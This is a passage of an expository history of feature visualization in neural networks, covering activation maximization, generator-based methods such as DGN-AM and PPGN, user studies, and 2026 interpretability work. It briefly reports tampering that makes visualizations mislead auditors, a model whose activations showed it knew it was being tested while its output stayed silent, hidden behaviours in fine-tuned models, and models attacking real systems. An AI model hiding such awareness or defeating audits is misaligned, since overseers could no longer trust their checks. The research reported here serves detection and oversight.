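| clipping by contribution | sets the pixels that affect the activation least to zero | details irrelevant to the neuron |

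Measuring each pixel's contribution exactly would require rerunning the network once per pixel, with that pixel set to zero. The researchers instead estimated the contribution by multiplying each of the pixel's three colour values by its gradient, adding the products and taking the absolute value of the sum.

Blurring matters because fine patterns can otherwise dominate the image. Suppose an image consists of a coarse pattern and a fine one, both starting at strength 0. The gradient is 1 for the coarse pattern and 10 for the fine one, and the step size η is 0.1. Each step adds 0.1 to the coarse pattern and 1 to the fine one, so after ten steps their strengths are (1, 10).

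If a blur now follows each step and multiplies the coarse pattern by 0.9 and the fine one by 0.1, the coarse strength c approaches 0.9, the solution of c = 0.9(c + 0.1), and the fine strength f approaches about 0.11, the solution of f = 0.1(f + 1). The coarse pattern ends up about eight times as strong as the fine one, although the gradient has not changed.

Real gradients seem to favour fine patterns, and Yosinski and colleagues offered a tentative explanation. In conv1, the five edge detectors for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest patterns averaged only 5.4. For both to influence conv2, the weights from the fine detectors may have to be larger. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so it would then produce larger gradients for fine detail.

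The researchers set the strength of each operator by trying 300 random combinations and choosing four that produced different styles of picture. Their favorite blurred the image every fourth step, with almost no decay and no clipping. They reported that, with these settings, a viewer can guess the class of nearly every fc8 neuron from a set of its images. But they judged this themselves, knowing the answers, and had chosen the settings for how the images looked. In the same year, Google's DeepDream made famous a related technique that exaggerates the patterns a layer detects in ordinary photographs.

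The improved pictures led Yosinski and colleagues to reconsider the conclusion of the fooling paper. Some of the new images, such as those of beetles, had structure that extended over more than 100 pixels. This suggested that the classifier had learned that structure, since hand-written operators like blurring contain no information about beetles. It counted against a common explanation for fooling, that a classifier learns a jaguar's spots and ignores its four legs, in which case no search through a classifier could draw a whole jaguar. The researchers conjectured that earlier image priors had been too weak, and that with a better one, perhaps learned from data, the same classifiers might yield realistic images. The group's later image generators tested this.

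### Do the images help people predict a neuron's response?

By 2017 the technique had become more popular. Chris Olah and two co-authors published *Feature Visualization* (2017), with images for every channel of GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. They defended synthetic images mainly on the grounds that they separate what causes a channel to respond from what merely appears alongside it. Dog eyes nearly always appear with the rest of a dog's face, so the photographs that activate a channel most cannot show which of the two it responds to, while an optimized image should contain only what makes it respond. They conceded that feature visualization alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding.

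In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much people learn from such images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated an InceptionV1 channel and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In some trials the reference images were synthetic, made with Olah's method, and in others they were photographs.

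Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, with 72% correct for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on channels picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones.

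Photographs may have an unfair advantage in a test about photographs. The researchers answered that the purpose is to explain how networks handle natural images. But the test doesn't address Olah's defence, since a person can match dog photographs to dog photographs without knowing whether the eyes or the whole face matters.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a second test to measure how well the visualizations help people understand what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, one with a square patch where it reduced the activation most and one with the patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds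 to eyes should pick the copy with the eyes visible. The study used 323 crowd workers, and each saw only one kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| none | 60% |
| synthetic | 67% |
| photographs, mixed or blurred photographs | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped slightly, but no more than the alternatives. A simple rule that ignores the channel and keeps the main object visible scored 63%. Two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The patches were all the same size and shape, and may often have been too crude to separate an eye from a face.

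The "mixed" condition, which showed five photographs and four synthetic images, was the closest to the toolbox's display, and it had no advantage either. But both studies used Olah's images of one network, and no participant could move objects in front of a camera. The studies are evidence against relying on still pictures, but they did not test the toolbox's interactive method.

### Can the images be wrong about a network?

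Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network in which a neuron's visualization doesn't match its behaviour on photographs. They started with one neuron that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. A new neuron receives both activations, but the classifier's output always suppresses one of them, so the new neuron copies the feather neuron on photographs and the donut neuron on synthetic images. Activation maximization gives the new neuron only synthetic images, so it produces an image of a donut even though the neuron responds only to feathers in photographs.

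When they did this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, the network's accuracy on photographs fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. The added classifier was right 99.5% of the time, which fits the earlier finding that a retrained ImageNet network easily recognized the look of CPPN images.

A second trick, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that synthetic images usually activate a channel far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added filters that activate only at those higher levels. All 512 channels in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same visualization, with no change in accuracy. This matters for audits because a company with something to hide could tamper with its network in this way. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had proposed in their 2019 review that feature visualization become part of the testing of AI applications.

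Tampering may be rare, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked ordinary networks. If a synthetic image of a cat shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same intermediate neurons as photographs of cats do. They found that networks process the synthetic images largely along different paths, and concluded that these images do not explain how networks process natural ones. They also proved that feature visualization is guaranteed to be reliable only if much is already known about the network.

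That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results of Borowski's participants, who could not have reached 82% if the images carried no information about natural inputs. The two findings are compatible if a synthetic image shares some features with real images and adds others that exploit the network, as the fooling images do. A viewer can't tell these two kinds of features apart from the image alone.

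### Interpretability in 2026

Some of the difficulty may come from InceptionV1, the network that all this work studied. Cammarata, a former collaborator of Olah's now at the company Goodfire, revisits it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata blames the old confusion on design faults and weak tools, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The hypothesis would not fully explain the shortcomings of the synthetic images, because photographs explained the same InceptionV1 channels better.

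Researchers have also returned to studying single neurons in language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that the activity of these neurons can be predicted from concise descriptions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether such neurons are useful. Neurons chosen to detect harmful text generally did so better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models.

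Other researchers translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, though its output never mentioned this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

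The largest teams have meanwhile narrowed their aims. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team's main goal had been to fully understand the mechanisms of networks by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

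Lindsey gives practical reasons. Models have carried out unwanted actions, including attacks on real computer systems, and investigators need to know why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch less. Anthropic already runs monitors based on models' internal activity, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

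## 2016–2017: drawing a neuron's preferred images with generator networks

One neuron may respond to several quite different kinds of image, but the methods of 2015 did not account for this. The class neuron for "grocery store", for example, has to respond to both rows of fruit and a shopfront seen from the car park. Activation maximization doesn't specify which of these to draw, so different parts of the picture may develop into fragments of different scenes. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) called these kinds of image the neuron's facets and drew each one separately.

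### Drawing each facet separately

For a class neuron, the method starts with the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class. It then

- records the 4,096 activations of fc7 for each photograph;
- compresses each list of activations to a point on a flat map, where photographs that the network represents similarly lie close together;
- divides the map into ten clusters;
- averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and starts activation maximization from that blurry average instead of from noise.

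The "bell pepper" neuron yielded separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, and the "movie theater" neuron yielded images of both the seats inside and the façade at night. For neurons in the middle of the network, the researchers used the 1,000 validation images that activated each neuron most. Neurons in conv1 and conv2 had no noticeably different facets, but from conv3 upwards the facets became more varied. One fc6 neuron produced what looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so the neuron may represent something like "underwater".

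The starting image influenced the result but did not fully determine it. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a blend of two photographs, the search usually produced one facet or the other, not a hybrid. Starting from photographs of stuffed peppers produced images of whole peppers, perhaps because the network had never learned to associate the stuffing with the class. A weakness of the method is that the user has to choose the number of facets in advance.

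### Searching a generator's codes

Three months later the group replaced hand-designed image priors with a learned one. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator network that Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg had trained to rebuild photographs from their fc6 activations in CaffeNet. The generator's input, called the code, is a list of 4,096 numbers.

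The generator's training had three goals. The rebuilt image should match the photograph pixel by pixel, produce similar activations in CaffeNet's pooled conv5 layer, and be classified as real by a discriminator, a second network trained at the same time to tell generated images from photographs. The last goal comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs).

The group called their method DGN-AM, for deep generator network activation maximization. It connects the finished generator to the network under study and repeats four steps:

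1. The generator turns the current code h into an image G(h).
2. The network under study computes the activation a of the chosen neuron for that image.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the neuron back through the image and the generator to the code.
4. The program changes the code slightly to raise the activation.

The weights of both networks stay fixed. The search looks for the code

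ĥ = arg max_h [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖],

where λ = 0.005 sets a mild penalty on large codes. The program also clips every number in the code to the range from 0 to 3σ, where σ comes from the spread of that fc6 neuron's activations on validation photographs. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 activations are never negative. Clipping keeps the code close to those that real photographs produce, and it improved the images substantially.

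The search can reach only images that the generator can draw, which rules out most of the static and fine patterns that a search over pixels finds. The results also depended on the layer. Generators that rebuilt images from conv3 or conv5 activations produced repeated fragments, while those for fc6 and fc7 produced coherent objects. The researchers suggested that this was because each number in a convolutional code describes only a small patch, so the code does not determine whether the picture contains one robin or four.

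The same generator was trained only on ImageNet, but it also drew recognizable scenes for an AlexNet trained on MIT Places, a set of 2.5 million photographs of 205 types of place. Image quality was lower for GoogLeNet and lower still for a 50-layer ResNet, although both were trained on ImageNet. Either the generator suits networks that resemble CaffeNet, or the gradient deteriorates as it passes through more layers. The method also drew human and animal faces poorly when it targeted neurons in the middle layers.

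The researchers synthesized videos for a network that recognizes human activities and found that successive frames did not join up smoothly. This led them to shuffle the frames of a real video, which barely changed the network's classification.

### The neuron's preferences or the generator's?

A generator trained on photographs tends to produce images that look like photographs. The natural colours and whole objects in its images might therefore come from the generator rather than the neuron.

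Nguyen and colleagues tested this with three new CaffeNet-type networks. Each learned 1,000 classes of normal ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. The original generator, which had never trained on altered photographs, mostly drew normal objects for neurons of the normal classes. For neurons of the altered classes, it drew cut-up objects, false colours or washed-out detail.

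This shows that the generator does not force natural structure on every image, but it doesn't show that an ordinary neuron uses every detail in its picture. These networks had to distinguish normal photographs from altered ones, so training favoured neurons that respond to the arrangement, colour or sharpness of the image. Ordinary classifiers don't have to make that distinction. The paper argues that if the image for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. However, if most lawn mowers in the generator's training images were on grass, it might draw grass even when the neuron doesn't respond to it. Removing the grass and measuring the activation again would directly test whether the neuron does.

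The researchers also investigated why the method sometimes drew images without a clear object, such as the patches of fur it often drew for dog breeds. They took five such classes and moved the photographs showing standard views, such as a whole school bus or a terrier standing up, into five new classes. After they trained a network on all 1,005 classes, the method drew whole buses and standing dogs for the new classes' neurons. Standard views had made up only 2% of the original school bus photographs and 4% of the Irish terriers, compared with 31% for table lamps, which the method drew well. The missing objects therefore probably came from the choice of training photographs rather than a failure of the method.

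The choice of settings is harder to defend. The researchers tried random values for λ, the number of steps and the step size, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They also reported no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. One of the reviewers (2016) for NIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, asked why more recognizable images should then explain neurons any better. Another asked what the images add to the photographs that activate a neuron most. The later experiments by Borowski and colleagues made this question more pressing, because they found that photographs helped people more than synthetic images did. Those experiments did not test images from this generator, however.

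### Whole objects reconsidered

The toolbox paper had already questioned the fooling paper's inference that classifiers do not learn the structure of whole objects, and both 2016 papers rejected it. In the first, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that classifiers learn the global structure, details and context of objects, much as generative models do. The DGN-AM paper repeated this conclusion and cited its altered-class control as evidence that the structure does not come from the generator.

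The evidence for the new view is weaker than the pictures suggest. An average of 15 similar photographs already contains a rough layout, and a trained generator has learned to produce images in which the parts of objects fit together. Neither paper removed the global structure from an image and measured how much the activation fell. The images show that a whole object can strongly activate a class neuron, but this could also happen if the neuron responded mainly to parts.

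### PPGN: a prior, a classifier and some noise

DGN-AM tended to produce similar images for a given neuron. Its images of cardoons, a kind of thistle, were nearly all close-ups of the plant on a green background, much like the nine photographs that most activated the neuron. To capture the variety of the whole class, *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) introduced PPGN, a method that draws samples from a probability distribution instead of searching for maximum activation.

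The distribution follows from Bayes' rule. For an image x and a class y,

p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x) / p(y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x).

The classifier supplies p(y|x). The other factor, p(x), is the part that the fooling paper had found missing. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(y) drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on x. This gives an update with three terms:

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ ∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + ε₂ ∂log p(y|x_t)/∂x_t + N(0, ε₃²)

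The ε₁ term moves the image towards realistic images of any kind. The ε₂ term moves it towards the chosen class, and the last term adds random noise so that the process keeps visiting different images. The update approximates a standard sampling method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. The full algorithm also rejects some steps, which requires the value of p(x). PPGN accepts every step, so it needs only the gradient of log p(x).

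A denoising autoencoder can estimate that gradient. This is a network R that learns to restore data after someone has added random noise with variance σ². If an input looks unnatural, the network's output lies closer to natural data, and the difference gives the direction of the correction:

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

With enough capacity and training, the approximation becomes exact as σ approaches zero.

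Earlier methods turn out to be special cases of the same update. With (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) = (0, 1, 0), only the class term remains. All images then count as equally likely, and the result is a fooling image. Now suppose p(x) is a Gaussian, a bell curve centred on the average image, which has the value zero. The gradient of its logarithm is proportional to −x. With (λ, 1, 0), and the constants absorbed into λ, the update becomes

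x_{t+1} = (1 − λ)x_t + ∂log p(y|x_t)/∂x_t,

which is L2 decay, one of the toolbox's hand-designed priors. DGN-AM applies the same rule to the code.

The framework also offers an explanation for why Simonyan and colleagues got worse pictures from the softmax probability than from the raw class score. The gradient of the probability P_c contains P_c itself as a factor, so it is close to zero while the class is still unlikely. PPGN uses the gradient of log P_c, which doesn't have this factor.

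### Five versions and their scores

The researchers compared several ways to supply the prior. All except the first work on the 4,096-number fc6 code.

| Version | Prior | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPGN-x | autoencoder for pixels | blurry images that change slowly |
| DGN-AM | Gaussian for codes | good images, but little variety |
| PPGN-h | separate seven-layer autoencoder for codes | quality and variety similar to DGN-AM |
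| Joint PPGN-h | generator and encoder together, trained with noise | better images, fastest change |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | the same pair, trained without noise | best images, slightly slower change |

In the joint versions, the generator turns a code into an image, and the lower layers of AlexNet turn that image back into a code. The difference between the two codes replaces R(x) − x. The best version used (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷). Without the first term, a run for "planetarium" kept showing the same building. With a small value for that term, the run moved from one planetarium to another, and with too large a value, it drifted to images unrelated to the class.

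The theory fits this best version only loosely, because an autoencoder trained without noise is not formally a denoising autoencoder, and noise of 10⁻¹⁷ is practically zero. The researchers arrived at both choices by experiment.

They measured quality by the share of images that Google's Inception network assigned to the intended class. For diversity, they counted the classes whose generated images varied more than the photographs in ImageNet's least varied class. The comparison included AC-GAN, which had produced the largest ImageNet images until then.

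| Images | Size in pixels | Assigned to intended class | Sufficiently diverse classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 999 of 1,000 |
| PPGN | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 829 of 1,000 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 770 of 1,000 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | 847 of 1,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues called the two methods similarly diverse, citing 829 and 847 classes. At equal size the gap is wider, 770 against 847. The quality score may also favour PPGN, because PPGN adjusts its images until one classifier is confident, and the fooling paper had found that such confidence partly carries over to other classifiers. But the quality gap is more than 40 percentage points, too large to dismiss on those grounds, and PPGN's images look far more realistic than earlier ones.

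### Captions, missing patches and a face detector

PPGN is called "plug and play" because users can replace the classifier without retraining the generator. With a captioning network in the classifier's place, PPGN drew images to match a description, and "red car" and "blue car" gave suitably different results. These images were lower in quality than those drawn for classes. The method failed on people and giraffes, which are not ImageNet classes, and it sometimes produced unrecognizable images that the captioning network scored highly. The learned prior therefore reduced the fooling problem but did not remove it.

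PPGN could also fill in a missing patch of 100 × 100 pixels in a photograph. It often drew the right object, such as the missing part of a bird, but the edges did not line up with the surroundings. Adding a penalty for mismatched pixels reduced this problem. Photoshop's fill tool still often matched local detail better, but PPGN was often better at completing objects.

The most useful result for studying single neurons concerned neuron 196 in conv5, which earlier work had identified as a face detector. PPGN's images for this neuron included human faces from several angles, dog faces and masks, but also houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. The researchers suggested that unexpected images like these houses could help predict a network's mistakes. Testing the neuron on photographs of similar houses would show whether it responds to real ones too.

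### Preferred images for neurons in monkeys

Neuroscientists cannot show a neuron every possible image, the same problem that DGN-AM addresses in artificial networks. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used the generator of Dosovitskiy and Brox to evolve images for neurons in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. They cited the DGN-AM paper as evidence that the generator could produce strong stimuli for several convnets.

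A living neuron provides no gradient, so they used a genetic algorithm. In each generation, a monkey looked at 40 images while electrodes recorded how strongly the neuron fired. The program then kept the ten best codes and made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating codes, for up to 250 generations. The response to the synthetic images changed significantly over the generations in 45 of 46 experiments, almost always increasing. Responses to the best synthetic and best natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and in 24 of these the neuron responded more strongly to the synthetic images. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) later tested the method systematically on convnet neurons.

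Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, provide evidence on whether the generator or the neuron determines the picture. For each site in the monkeys' brains, they ran the search twice, once with the original generator, whose images tend to look like textures, and once with BigGAN, which draws photorealistic objects. For one site, the search produced a brown curved surface with the first generator and a bird on grass with the second. The site responded about equally to both, and the curve of the surface resembled the bird's neck.

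Across all sites, the two final images from the same site looked different overall but shared local features more often than images from different sites did. The similarity was small but statistically significant. Wang and Ponce conclude that these neurons respond to local patterns that recur in many objects rather than to templates of whole objects. If so, the neuron determines part of the picture and the generator fills in the rest, a possibility that the 2016 altered-class control could not exclude.

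They ran the same comparison on convnets. In every layer, including the last, the texture-like images activated neurons more strongly than BigGAN's objects did. This counts somewhat against the view that class neurons respond mainly to whole objects. But the original generator may give the search more freedom, because it has 4,096 numbers to adjust compared with BigGAN's 256, and because it learned to invert a convnet's features.

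### Plug-and-play control of text and diffusion models

PPGN's direct successor generates text. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, including Yosinski as a co-senior author, reused PPGN's formula p(x|a) ∝ p(a|x) p(x), where x is now a passage of text and a is an attribute such as a topic or a positive tone. A 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 provides p(x). The attribute model, p(a|x), can be as small as a list of words or a single trained layer.

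Before each new word, the method takes 3 to 10 gradient steps on GPT-2's stored activations for the text so far to make the attribute more likely, while keeping the predictions close to those of the unmodified model. Without that constraint, the text soon becomes unrealistic, and Dathathri and colleagues compare it to fooling images.

Later image generators used the same combination. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at every step. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) multiplied the model's distribution for the next step by a classifier's p(y|x), which shifts each step along the gradient of log p(y|x). Unlike PPGN's classifier, theirs was trained on noisy images, and they could make its gradient ten times stronger without producing adversarial examples. They credit the technique to earlier work on diffusion models, some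 of it from 2015, so the similarity to PPGN does not show that PPGN influenced them. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) then removed the separate classifier and combined the estimates of two diffusion models, one that receives the class label and one that does not.
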